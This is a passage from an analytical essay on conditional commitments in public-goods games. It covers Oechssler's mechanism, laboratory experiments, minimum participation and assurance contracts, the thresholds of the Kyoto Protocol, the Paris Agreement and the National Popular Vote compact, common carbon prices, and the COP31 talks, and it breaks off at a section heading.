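A party can use its first offer to keep what the parties have already achieved and its second to propose something better. Suppose the two parties in the earlier game have reached efforts of 0.4, which gives each 0.736, and party 1 would like both to move to 0.6. If it could file only one offer and changed it to 0.6 for 0.6, party 2's effort of 0.4 would no longer meet the condition, and both would drop back to 0.3 and get 0.721. With two offers, party 1 can repeat 0.4 for 0.4 and add 0.6 for 0.6. Efforts stay at 0.4 until party 2 adds the same offer. The organiser can then pick 0.6 for both, which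 becomes the new starting point.

Oechssler assumes that the parties choose "unexploitable better responses". A pair of offers is a better response if it leaves a party at least as well off as before when the others stick to their revised offers. It is unexploitable if the others cannot make any deal feasible that would leave the party worse off than it is now. If party 1 offered 0.6 for an effort of only 0.5, this would be a better response, because party 2 is currently at 0.4 and nothing would change. But it would be exploitable, because party 2 could offer exactly 0.5. Party 2 would then get 0.763 and party 1 would get 0.730. To be safe, party 1 has to ask for at least about 0.53.

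A party that makes an unexploitable offer can still lose the deal. If another party withdraws and no feasible deal remains, everyone returns to business as usual, which Oechssler does not count as exploitation.

### Why the process reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome

Oechssler's proof has two parts. The first shows that once the parties reach an outcome they all prefer to business as usual, no party's payoff can fall. Nobody drops the offer that supports this outcome, since that would send everyone back to business as usual. Nobody files an offer that could lead to a worse deal either, because that offer would be exploitable.

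The second part shows that the parties do not get stuck. If an outcome is not Pareto-optimal, some other outcome would benefit at least one party and harm none. There is some chance that all parties add an offer that fits this better outcome in the same round and that the organiser then picks it. However small this chance is, the improvement will happen eventually if the parties keep going, and afterwards they cannot go back. If they reach an outcome that a party likes less than business as usual, that party can withdraw and the process starts again. The result holds even if some parties do not care what the others contribute.

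The parties do not need to know what the others want, and nobody has to force them to take part. But the proof depends on several assumptions:

- **Binding offers.** Each party must carry out what it owes in the current round. It may change its offers in the next round, so a party that invests for decades still runs the risk that the others will return to business as usual.
- **Short-sighted parties.** Each party expects the others to repeat their revised offers. Oechssler points to experiments in which people in repeated public goods games behaved roughly like this. A government might look further ahead and turn down an improvement in the hope of better terms later, and the proof does not cover this kind of bargaining.
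- **Contributions that never hurt the others.** A party may not lose when others contribute more, and it cares only about their total, not about who contributes.

The proof also sets no limit on how long the process takes, and Oechssler concedes that it may be rather slow in some games. This matters for climate negotiators, who meet only once a year. He suggests that when each party has only one kind of contribution to make, the organiser could always pick the feasible combination with the largest total. This would help if more effort is always better for the group. It could backfire in the two-party game, because if both parties had reached 0.8, the organiser would keep picking 0.8 even after both had added an offer of 0.6 for 0.6.

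The result requires the parties to play repeatedly. If they play only once, the mechanism has many Nash equilibria, including one in which everyone stays at business as usual.

### Results with human players

Several laboratory experiments have compared mechanisms of this kind with an ordinary public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) tested the version in which people either contribute or don't. Players contributed significantly more than in the ordinary game. The theory had predicted every outcome that proved stable, both when players valued the shared good equally and knew it, and when they valued it differently and did not know each other's valuations.

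The evidence for the version with two offers is more mixed. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, found that when players knew each other's valuations, almost 80 per cent of outcomes were Pareto-optimal and contributions were significantly higher than in the ordinary game. When they did not, contributions were fairly high and did not decline over time, but players in the ordinary game contributed just as much. This is a serious qualification because governments rarely know how much others value a shared good.

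Oechssler and colleagues also tested whether players need the second offer. Players who could make only one offer contributed less in the early rounds but a similar amount later. The second offer seems to have helped players reach a good outcome sooner, although in theory they might never have reached it with only one.

Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods*, tested a simpler arrangement with 96 students in Istanbul, who played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 points, and each point contributed to a group project paid 0.4 points to every member. The students could consent to an agreement that took effect only if all four consented. The agreement committed each member to contribute all 20 points in half of the groups and 10 points in the other half. If anyone refused, each student contributed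 an amount they had chosen separately.

| | Agreement on 20 points each | Agreement on 10 points each |
|---|---|---|
| Students who consented | 93% | 81% |
| Rounds in which a group reached agreement | 93 of 120 | 56 of 120 |
| Average share of points contributed, all rounds | about 81% | about 40% |
| Payoff with agreement | 32 | 26 |
| Average payoff without agreement | 21.8 | 23.7 |

In the first round, five of the twelve groups with each version reached agreement. Agreement rates then diverged, and from the third round on, at least nine of the twelve groups with the 20-point version reached agreement in each round.

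Students accepted the less demanding 10-point agreement less readily than the more demanding one. Those who refused it chose to contribute 9.2 points on average if it failed, compared with 3.9 for those who consented. Gürdal and colleagues think that some refused in order to show the group that it could do better. These larger contributions faded without a binding agreement. The students could not propose contributing 20 points in return for 20, which the second offer in the conditional contribution mechanism would have allowed.

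The students also learned to protect themselves. The safest choice was to consent to the agreement and contribute nothing if it failed. At first only about 15 to 20 per cent of choices were of this kind, but by the tenth round more than half were, which fits Oechssler's assumption that players come to avoid offers that others can exploit. The experiment does not show how much the agreements raised contributions, because no group played without one. In ordinary public goods games, contributions usually decline from round to round.

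Groups of four are small compared with the number of countries in a climate agreement. According to Oechssler, *I will if you will in climate mitigation* (Casari, Ordaz Cuevas and Tavoni, 2025) found that the conditional contribution mechanism works in laboratory groups of up to 15. Fifteen parties could include most of the largest emitters, but laboratory players face no elections or lobbies and cannot break their promises.

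Oechssler mentions only one test outside the laboratory, the fundraiser for Ukraine described earlier, which he and Georg Weizsäcker called "Your contribution squared". A promise of €100, for example, took effect only if promises totalled at least €10,000, the square of 100. A donor who doubted that 100 people would join could name a smaller sum. Oechssler gives no comparison with an ordinary appeal, so it is unclear whether the condition persuaded anyone to give more.

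## Deciding how many must join

In the schemes of the previous section, each party chose its own condition. With a minimum participation rule, the agreement sets one condition for everybody, which is that no member owes anything until enough parties have joined. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) cites an analysis by Rutz that found hardly any international environmental treaties without such a rule. The rule spares early joiners from having to contribute alone. It can also give each party a reason to join, depending on where the drafters set the minimum.

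### How the minimum changes each party's choice

In the game that the students in Istanbul played, four parties have 20 points each, and every point contributed gives all four parties 0.4 points each. Suppose an agreement commits each member to contribute all 20 points, while outsiders contribute nothing. Each cell of the table shows what a party gets by joining, followed by what it gets by staying out.

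| Other parties that join | No minimum | Minimum of three | Minimum of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32, 44 | 32, 44 | 32, 20 |
| 2 | 24, 36 | 24, 20 | 20, 20 |
| 1 | 16, 28 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| 0 | 8, 20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |

Without a minimum, a party always gets 12 points more by staying out. With a minimum of four, a party that refuses when the other three have joined makes the agreement fail and loses 12 points. Economists call a party in this position pivotal. With a minimum of three, a party gains 4 points by joining if exactly two others have joined, but loses 12 if all three have. Three parties therefore join and get 24 each, while the fourth gets 44.

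Under either minimum, a party risks nothing by joining early, because it gets 20 points if too few others follow. But "nobody joins" is still an equilibrium, as with the conditional offers in the previous section. Gerber and colleagues suggest that this equilibrium is inherently unstable, because each party is indifferent between joining and staying out.

A minimum of four works best here because all four parties gain from full cooperation. Suppose instead that each point is worth only 0.2 to party D. If everybody contributed, D would get 16, so it refuses and the other three stay at 20. With a minimum of three, they could go ahead without D and get 24 each.

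Even a party that gains from the agreement can exploit its veto. If D, like the others, values each point at 0.4, each of the others gains 12 points if D signs. D could demand almost 36 points for signing if the others believed it would otherwise refuse.

### Why stable agreements are often small

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded that treaties with no outside authority to enforce them can do little to improve on business as usual when many countries share the resource. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, set out a simple model of such treaties. Countries first decide whether to join. The members then do what is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself. An agreement is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

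Suppose a country pays 1 to cut its emissions, and each country's cut brings a benefit of *c* to every country. A group of *m* members gains *mc* from each member's cut, so the members cut only if *mc* is at least 1. In the game above, *c* is 0.4, so three members gain 1.2 from each cut and go ahead, but two would gain only 0.8 and would not. An agreement of three is therefore stable, because the other two would stop cutting if one left. An agreement of four is unstable, because the other three would keep cutting if one left, and the country that left would benefit without paying.

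In general, the stable number of members is 1/*c*, rounded up. The table applies this to 100 countries.

| Benefit of one cut to each country (*c*) | Net gain per country if all 100 cut | Members of a stable agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 39 | 3 |
| 0.06 | 5 | 17 |
| 0.015 | 0.5 | 67 |

The agreement is smallest when cooperation is most valuable. When each cut brings large benefits, even a few countries will keep cutting after one of them leaves, so a country loses little by leaving.

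This pattern depends on how costs rise with effort. Karp and Sakamoto present a version in which each further unit of effort costs more than the last, as in the two-party game of the first section. The number of members then does not depend on how harmful emissions are. If costs rise with the square of effort, three countries join, however many there are. If costs rise almost in proportion to effort, nearly all join. Karp and Sakamoto therefore reject the general claim that countries cooperate least when cooperation is most valuable. They also note that governments concluded 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements between 1800 and 2018, counting amendments and protocols, and that some of these attracted many members.

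A minimum participation rule can make a much larger agreement stable. If 100 countries set the minimum at 100, any country that stays out ends the agreement and loses its own share of the gain. But this threat is credible only if the other 99 would actually abandon the agreement when one country refuses. In the second row of the table, each of them would give up a net gain of 4.94 by doing so. They would be tempted to lower the minimum and go ahead, and a country that expects this can safely refuse. No court can hold sovereign states to the rule they wrote, so I think this temptation is the rule's main weakness in theory.

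Karp and Sakamoto are more hopeful about renegotiation. In their dynamic model, any country can reopen the talks in any period. Members soon abandon a small agreement because they have little to lose and may free-ride on the next one. They keep a large agreement if they doubt that another large one would follow soon. Patient countries can reach an effective agreement after several failures, as long as they think success is possible but difficult. The model does not require a minimum number of members, but it assumes that the countries are alike.

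### Testing a weaker rule

Drafters who fear a veto may prefer a lower minimum. Gerber and colleagues tested whether this helps, using groups of four with payoffs in the same proportions as in the first table. They compared three rules:

1. The agreement took effect only if all four players joined.
2. It took effect if at least three joined.
3. The players first tried to get all four to join. If that failed, they decided again, and three were enough.

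The weaker rule produced slightly fewer agreements, although the difference was not statistically significant. Groups earned the most under the first and third rules, both of which began by requiring everyone to join.

Renegotiation was a worry under the third rule because the players knew that three of them could go ahead later. Each therefore had a reason to refuse at first and hope to become the free rider. One version of the theory predicts that only agreements of three would form. The good overall result suggests that an initial demand for unanimity can work even when everybody knows the fallback.

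A substantial share of groups formed agreements of three under the second and third rules, so many players evidently tolerated a free rider, even though members of such an agreement get 24 points while the outsider gets 44. It therefore seems unlikely that the weaker rule failed to help because players resented this gap enough to prefer no agreement.

Gerber and colleagues expect their findings to hold in more complex settings. I am less sure, because their players were identical and all gained from full participation. Unanimity does the most damage when a party loses by joining, as party D did, and none of their players were in that position.

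### Money back if the target is missed

An assurance contract applies the same idea to money. People pledge towards a shared good, and the organiser returns their contributions if the total falls short. Suppose five neighbours want a streetlight that costs €100 and is worth €30 to each of them. If each pledges €20, a neighbour who cuts the pledge to €19 to save €1 leaves the total short and loses the €10 net gain from the streetlight.

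Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, proved that this arrangement leads to efficient outcomes, after setting aside equilibria that rest on unreasonable choices or would break down if people made small mistakes. It works because the group gets much less if one person gives slightly less. But the refund does not determine who pays. Four neighbours could pay €25 each and the fifth nothing, and none of the four would gain by paying less.

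The proof assumes that everyone knows what the streetlight is worth to everyone else. Without that knowledge, people may pledge too little and hope that others make up the difference. The result is also harder to extend to goods that come in several sizes. If the group can choose one, two or three streetlights, a single round of pledges no longer guarantees an efficient number, so Bagnoli and Lipman need a sequence of rounds.

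The laboratory evidence is mixed. Bagnoli and McKee tested the arrangement in 1991 with groups of five and ten, who played repeatedly and got their money back if they missed the target. Most groups learned to reach it. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, let people play only once. Players often failed to coordinate, and the thresholds the experimenters imposed were ineffective at best and often reduced efficiency. This held for several threshold levels and refund rates. Practice probably explains much of the difference, but countries rarely get repeated attempts at the same treaty.

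The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a stronger version in 1998, which he called a dominant assurance contract. An entrepreneur promises to pay a bonus to everyone who signs if too few people sign. In the streetlight example, suppose each neighbour who signs pays €22 if all five sign, and receives €5 otherwise.

| | The other four all sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | gain of €8 | gain of €5 |
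| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Signing is now better whatever the others do, so "nobody signs" is no longer an equilibrium. All five sign, and the entrepreneur keeps €10 and never pays the bonus. But if one neighbour values the streetlight at only €10 and refuses, the entrepreneur owes the other four €20. The entrepreneur could guard against this by requiring only four signatures, but then a neighbour who expects four others to sign is better off refusing and enjoying the light for free. A climate treaty also has no obvious entrepreneur to put up the bonus and bear the risk of failure.

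Without a refund, people who join early risk paying for an effort that fails. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) models a group in which people join over time, pay their cost when they join and know only their own cost. Each new member makes success more likely, but a slow start makes the rest suspect that few others are willing. Whenever success takes more than one person, there is some chance that people permanently stop joining before the group reaches its target, even if enough of them would have been willing to pay.

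Large groups do worse in this model unless the required share falls faster than the cube root of one over the group's size. A group a thousand times larger can therefore require at most roughly a tenth of the share. A treaty with a participation rule avoids part of this problem, because a country that ratifies early usually owes little until the treaty takes effect.

### When nobody knows where the danger lies

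A threshold may also be physical, such as a temperature beyond which an ice sheet collapses. If countries knew exactly where it lay, each country's contribution could decide whether they avoided crossing it, much as in the streetlight example. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Groups of ten could contribute up to 200 units in total, and each player lost €15 if the group missed the target.

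Most groups reached the target when players knew it was 150 units, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

If every target between 100 and 200 is equally likely, each additional unit in that range reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the player who contributes it and €1.50 to the group. The more expensive units cost €1 each, so contributing one benefited the group but left the contributor worse off, which put the players back in an ordinary free-rider problem.

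A participation rule can restore a sharp threshold, because the drafters choose how many must join and everyone can read the number. The rule makes joining pivotal, but it cannot ensure that the members do enough to avoid the danger.

### Three legal triggers

The Kyoto Protocol required ratification by at least 55 parties, including developed countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of all developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which accounted for about 36 per cent, rejected the treaty in 2001. Russia accounted for about 17 per cent. Without either country, the rest could reach only about 47 per cent, so Russia had a veto.

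Russia used the veto to win concessions. In November 2001, the other parties nearly doubled the credit that Russia could claim for managing its forests, from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004, the EU backed Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after governments adopted it.

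The Paris Agreement kept both numbers but counted the whole world's greenhouse gas emissions. The largest emitter, China, accounted for about 20 per cent, so no single country could block the agreement. It took effect in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption. The broader count helped, but members also took on lighter obligations, since each sets its own target.

The US National Popular Vote Interstate Compact sets its threshold in electoral votes, which formally decide presidential elections. Most states now give all their electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state. Compact members promise to give theirs to the nationwide popular-vote winner instead, once members together hold 270 of the 538 votes. Virginia joined in April 2026 (Lopez 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort*), bringing the total to 222 votes from 18 states and the District of Columbia. *Democrats Now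 Have the Power to Nullify the Electoral College. Here’s How* (Greene 2026) gave the same count on 17 November.

The compact is 48 electoral votes short of the 270 it needs. All its members are Democratic-led, and in the November elections Democrats won full control of five more states. National Popular Vote (2026), the campaign for the compact, sees this as a way to reach 270 during 2027. The National Archives' *Distribution of Electoral Votes* lists 19 votes for Pennsylvania, 15 for Michigan, 11 for Arizona, 10 for Wisconsin and 6 for Nevada. Together the five states have 61 votes, 13 more than the compact needs. If no other state joins, it needs both Pennsylvania and Michigan and at least two of the other three.

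The Associated Press' *Democrats have gained control in more states* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would need any two of Arizona, Michigan and Nevada to join them. This is slightly too favourable, because with Arizona and Nevada the compact would have only 268 of the 270 electoral votes it needs. Pennsylvania's governor supports a national popular vote and Wisconsin's is interested, but Arizona's declined to take a position, and the incoming governors of Michigan and Nevada did not respond to the agency's questions. A Democratic governor of Nevada vetoed the compact in 2019 because he thought it would weaken small states. Opponents will almost certainly challenge the compact in court.

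| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement | National Popular Vote compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of members | 55 | 55 | none |
| Minimum weight | 55% of developed countries' 1990 carbon dioxide | 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | 270 electoral votes |
| Could one party block it? | Russia, once the United States had refused | no | Pennsylvania or Michigan, if only the five states are in play |
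| Time to take effect | over seven years | under a year | not yet in effect |

The two climate treaties applied their tests only once, so when Canada later left Kyoto, the other members' obligations continued. The compact repeats its test for every presidential election. Its text, in the Massachusetts General Court's *An Act Relative to the Agreement Among the States*, requires the members to hold a majority on 20 July of the election year. A state is free to withdraw until the last six months of a president's term. If it withdraws after that, it remains bound until the next president or vice president has qualified, so it cannot back out once the votes are known. If all five states joined, the total would be 283, and any member with at least 14 votes could still stop the compact from taking effect by repealing its law in time.

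## Choosing between one common commitment and separate pledges

A participation rule sets how many parties must join an agreement, but not what they must do after joining. Members can each set their own target, as countries do under the Paris Agreement, or they can all accept the same standard. Economists who favour a common standard usually mean a carbon price, which is the amount emitters pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide through a tax or permits.

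David MacKay, Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft argued for a common carbon price in "Price carbon – I will if you will" (*Nature*, 2015), as the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman had in 2014. Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt summarise the reasoning in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (2022). A country that raises its own target bears the whole cost, while everybody shares the benefit. A country that argues for a higher common price knows that the others would have to charge it too, so it weighs the cost of its own cuts against the benefit of everybody's cuts and asks for roughly what it thinks best for the world.

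One common carbon price is also easier to negotiate than many separate emission caps. If some 190 countries bargain over caps, each wants a loose one for itself and tight ones for the rest. With a common price, a country can reduce its own obligation only by reducing everyone's. The price does not require equal cuts, because companies reduce emissions wherever that costs less than paying the price, so a country with many cheap ways to reduce emissions cuts more.

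### When the lowest proposal decides

The countries still need a rule for setting the level of the common commitment. Weitzman later considered majority voting, but a majority could then impose a price on countries that voted against it. Under a more cautious rule, every country proposes a level and the lowest proposal becomes the minimum for all, so no country has to do more than it proposed.

If the two equal parties in the game from the first section use this rule, their efforts rise together. Each then prefers a common effort of 0.6, which also maximizes the sum of their payoffs. The table shows party 1's payoff.

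| | Party 2 proposes 0.3 | Party 2 proposes 0.6 | Party 2 proposes 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 proposes 0.3 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.721 |
| Party 1 proposes 0.6 | 0.721 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Party 1 proposes 0.8 | 0.721 | 0.748 | 0.736 |

Whatever party 2 proposes, party 1 can't do better than proposing 0.6. If party 2 proposes less, the lower figure applies to both, so party 1 loses nothing by having proposed 0.6. If party 2 proposes more, party 1's proposal keeps the common level at 0.6, which is the level party 1 prefers. With separate pledges, each party would choose 0.3. Two proposals of 0.3 are still an equilibrium under the common rule because neither party can raise the minimum alone, but neither has any reason to propose so little.

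### Experiments with a common minimum

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, tested the rule in a Munich laboratory with 500 participants. In the main experiment, groups of four could invest in a joint project. The players had different amounts of money and gained different amounts from the project. Each did best by investing nothing, yet all gained if all invested. They first decided whether to join a negotiation, then exchanged proposals for three minutes, and then chose whether to commit. Schmidt and Ockenfels compared three kinds of negotiation:

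- **Separate pledges.** Each player committed only to an amount of their own choosing, as in Paris.
- **A tailored list.** Players proposed an amount for every member, and the list took effect only if all of them agreed on the same one. The Kyoto negotiators attempted something similar.
- **A common minimum.** The lowest proposal applied to everyone who had joined.

The table gives commitments and investments as percentages of the amount that would have been best for the group.

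| | Separate pledges | Tailored list | Common minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding agreements** | | | |
| Players who joined | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Average commitment | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| Average investment | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| **Non-binding agreements** | | | |
| Players who joined | 83% | 89% | 87% |
| Average promise | 65% | 25% | 78% |
| Average investment | 34% | 34% | 52% |

The common minimum did best even without enforcement, and players invested more under this unenforced version than under binding separate pledges. Enforcement also raised investment most under the common minimum, by 31 percentage points, compared with 11 for separate pledges and 14 for tailored lists. Players making separate pledges promised more but invested less when their pledges were not binding.

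The tailored list failed because players agreed on one only 43 per cent of the time, as each wanted the others to commit to more. When they did agree, they committed to 87 per cent of the best amount on average. In a control experiment with four identical players, equal shares were an obvious solution, and the tailored list did as well as the common minimum (58 and 57 per cent, against 41 for separate pledges). A common minimum therefore seems most useful when the parties differ and cannot agree on how to divide the burden.

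Hofmann and colleagues compared the two approaches at six one-day conferences in Germany and Switzerland, where student delegates represented ten parties, including the United States, China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia. At each conference, one committee negotiated separate national targets and another negotiated a common carbon price. Averaged over 2030 to 2050, the separate targets would have cut emissions by about 5 per cent and the common price by about 20 per cent. The difference was statistically significant only for 2050, and emissions in 2030 would have risen by about 8 per cent under both.

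More delegations supported the common price (93 per cent) than the agreement on separate targets (80 per cent), which surprised Hofmann and colleagues. Russia and Saudi Arabia often promised their votes in return for a lower price. The other countries would probably have set a much higher price without them, especially for 2030.

The comparison favoured the price because the organisers told those delegates that countries had already agreed to have a common price and that a border tax on carbon would accompany it. Real governments would first have to agree on both. Schmidt and Ockenfels likewise chose the form of negotiation for their players.

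### The case for separate pledges

Separate pledges can attract nearly every country, because none has to accept a target set by others. All 197 parties to the UN climate convention signed the Paris Agreement, whereas the Kyoto Protocol set targets only for developed countries. Members can still leave. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

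Governments also know best what they can get through their own parliaments. A carbon price may suit a country with large power stations better than one whose emissions come mostly from cattle or forest clearing. Governments can also revise their pledges as they learn. Solar and wind power have grown faster than forecast at the time of the Paris Agreement, so a country that pledged little in 2015 may find it cheap to pledge more now.

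A common minimum has a serious weakness of its own, because the least willing member sets the level. Schmidt and Ockenfels concede that with 192 countries, some would always refuse an ambitious policy, and a rule based on the lowest proposal would then prevent any cooperation. They would start with a few large emitters and use money and trade measures to bring in others later. Hofmann and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm in which everyone had to take part. About 60 per cent of groups raised their minimum over time until it approached the best level, but the rest stayed low throughout.

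### Do pledges and reviews change behaviour?

Supporters of separate pledges expect countries to raise them over time, partly because others are watching. In 2016, Barrett and Dannenberg tested this procedure, known as pledge and review, in a game where groups had to reach a threshold. Players proposed a group target, made individual pledges and then contributed. In some versions they could also grade each other, but the grades had no significant effect on contributions.

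Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, used a game about a public bad, meaning a harm that everyone shares. Their 371 participants in Singapore played in groups of three. In each round, a player chose to produce between 0 and 40 units and earned 12 points per unit, but lost all of that round's earnings if a disaster struck. The chance of disaster for each player was

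```
(total production / 100)²
```

Self-interested players would each produce 25.8 units, which gives a 60 per cent chance of disaster and expected earnings of about 124 points. If each produced 19.2 units, the chance would fall to 33 per cent and expected earnings would rise to about 154 points.

After three ordinary rounds, some groups began to make pledges. Every three rounds, each player pledged a maximum for their own production, the group voted on the pledges, and each player then decided whether to join the agreement. In some groups, members who exceeded their pledge lost 8 points for each extra unit. In others, players could move reputation points from one group member to another after each round, and the player with the most points at the end had a tree planted in their name.

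| | Average production | Average pledge | Players who joined | Pledges below the player's earlier production | Pledges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 23.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Peer evaluation only | 23.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 25.4 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and peer evaluation | 23.5 | 25.7 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and penalties | 24.0 | 26.3 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
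| Pledges, penalties and peer evaluation | 23.6 | 26.0 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

Production was practically the same in all six versions. Players joined and kept their pledges, but most had pledged only what they were already doing. The average pledge was higher than average production. Penalties made players more likely to keep their pledges, but players could avoid them by pledging little or not joining.

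Peer evaluation did no better. Players took points from those who produced a lot, but losing points did not lead anyone to produce less, and ambitious pledges earned no extra points. Evaluation may even have made pledges less ambitious, although that effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

This is strong evidence against relying on review to make pledges ambitious, at least among strangers who play for half an hour. It is weaker evidence about learning, because the cost of cutting production never changed during the game. No group negotiated a common standard, either. Del Ponte and colleagues also point out that Schmidt and Ockenfels did not include groups without commitments, so the Munich experiment cannot show how much separate pledges achieve compared with no commitments.

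### One price for rich and poor countries

A common price can be unfair. Poor countries have contributed less to past emissions, and the same price per tonne is a heavier burden on people with low incomes. A common price can also fail for practical reasons, as in the game with unequal parties from the section on matching rates. Each unit of effort in that game saves only 0.12 for party 1 but 0.24 for party 2, perhaps because party 1 is poor and has more urgent uses for its money.

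Without an agreement, party 1 makes an effort of 0.2 and party 2 an effort of 0.4. Any common minimum above 0.2 would leave party 1 worse off than no agreement. A minimum of 0.4, for example, would double party 1's effort without raising party 2's, and party 1's net gain would fall from 0.060 to 0.048. Party 1 therefore proposes 0.2 or less, which changes neither party's effort. The unequal players in Munich did not have this problem because none of them would have invested anything out of self-interest, so each had something to gain from committing the others.

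Transfers are one possible solution. The parties' combined net gain is largest when both make an effort of 0.6, with 0.036 going to party 1 and 0.180 to party 2. If party 2 then paid party 1 between 0.024 and 0.084, both would do better than without an agreement.

In the simulated conferences, India and South Africa objected to paying the same carbon price as rich countries. They eventually agreed, partly because they expected to suffer most from climate change and partly because they hoped a later conference would set up a Green Fund to help them. The participants were students, and real finance ministers would presumably want the money secured first. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that countries could pay into such a fund in proportion to their national income or past emissions, which would make the transfers a common commitment too. Each government could also keep the revenue from its own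 carbon price and return it to poorer households.

The other solution is to set different minimum prices. In 2021, staff at the International Monetary Fund proposed minimums for 2030 of $75 a tonne for advanced economies, $50 for richer emerging economies and $25 for poorer ones. They suggested starting with Canada, China, the EU, India, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Suppose the two unequal parties agree that party 2's floor will always be 1.41 times party 1's, and then negotiate only the general level. Both now want the same level, at which their efforts are 0.48 and 0.68. Matching produced the same efforts and the same net gains of 0.070 and 0.140.

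However, the parties must first agree on the ratio. Party 1 would prefer party 2's floor to be twice its own, because it would then gain 0.081 and party 2 only 0.108. If every country can argue for its own ratio, the talks are over a tailored list, and such talks failed more often than not in Munich. The IMF proposal limits the haggling by tying the floors to three broad income groups, but countries near a boundary would still have reason to argue about which group they belong in.

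### The Paris process after Antalya

Under the Paris Agreement, each country submits a new nationally determined contribution (NDC) every five years and should make it more ambitious than the last. Some NDCs contain a further target that depends on foreign finance. Countries report on their progress every two years, and experts review the reports. Every five years, a global stocktake assesses what countries have achieved together. Governments completed the first one in Dubai in 2023.

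A draft text from the latest annual conference, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), presents the process as a success. It reports that 167 parties have new nationally determined contributions (NDCs). It also notes that expected warming has fallen from more than 4°C, in some projections made before the Paris Agreement, to about 2.6°C if countries carry out their plans. The agreement probably explains only part of this drop, because renewable energy also became much cheaper.

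The new national pledges (NDCs) are far too small to meet the agreement's goals. The UN Environment Programme's latest assessment, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces, compares them with a path on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires emissions in 2035 to be 45 per cent below their 2025 level. The new pledges would reduce them by 11 to 15 per cent.

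Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects warming of 2.7°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments also meet all their targets for 2030 and 2035. Most governments have evidently promised little more than they are already doing, much like the players in Singapore. The projection falls to 2.1°C if they also meet their long-term targets, but most of today's ministers will have left office long before those are due.

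COP31, the conference that produced the draft, took place in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Turkey and Australia presided jointly and proposed an overarching "Antalya pact". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Many developing countries complained about the lack of progress on finance, including on a proposed target of $120 billion for adapting to climate change. The talks ran two days late and became the longest of any COP.

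Accounts differ on who was to blame. The EU said the text ignored climate science and was a step backwards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU rejects COP31 decision, citing failure to address science and fossil fuels* (2026). *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for insisting on a plan to move away from fossil fuels that more than 100 developing countries did not support. It also reports that many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its flaws. Chatterjee and Kung write for Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of rich countries' climate policies, and rely partly on unnamed sources.

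The conference decides by consensus, so a few determined parties can block a text. In Antalya, some of the parties that did so wanted a stronger one. Some of the students in Istanbul may have had a similar motive when they rejected the 10-point agreement. Refusing the pact also had limited consequences, because the Paris Agreement and all existing NDCs remain in force without it.

Governments still adopted decisions on other subjects, such as support for countries hit by climate disasters. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries endorsed a global target of meeting 35 per cent of final energy demand with electricity by 2035. Such coalitions can act without the least willing countries, but a global target does not specify how much each member has to do.

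*Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes talks in Antalya about whether future NDCs should follow common rules that make them quantifiable and comparable. The EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, the small island states and the least developed countries were in favour. China, speaking for a group of like-minded developing countries, called comparisons "intrusive", and Egypt regarded NDCs as a matter of national sovereignty. The countries failed to agree, so the subject returns to the agenda next year. Governments that object to measuring their pledges on a common scale are unlikely to accept a common price soon, so it is more realistic to try one first among a smaller group of willing countries.

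## Writing a condition that can be tested

A country that sets its own target can still make part of it depend on what others do. Many did so around the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009. A meeting of 29 leaders there produced the Copenhagen Accord, which the full conference only took note of. The accord gave developed countries until 31 January 2010 to file emission targets for 2020. Raman (2010) reports in *Developed countries' emission cuts pledges under Copenhagen Accord* that most of the pledges they filed were conditional. Of 39 developed countries, only Russia, Croatia and Belarus went further than they had before the summit.

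### The Copenhagen offers

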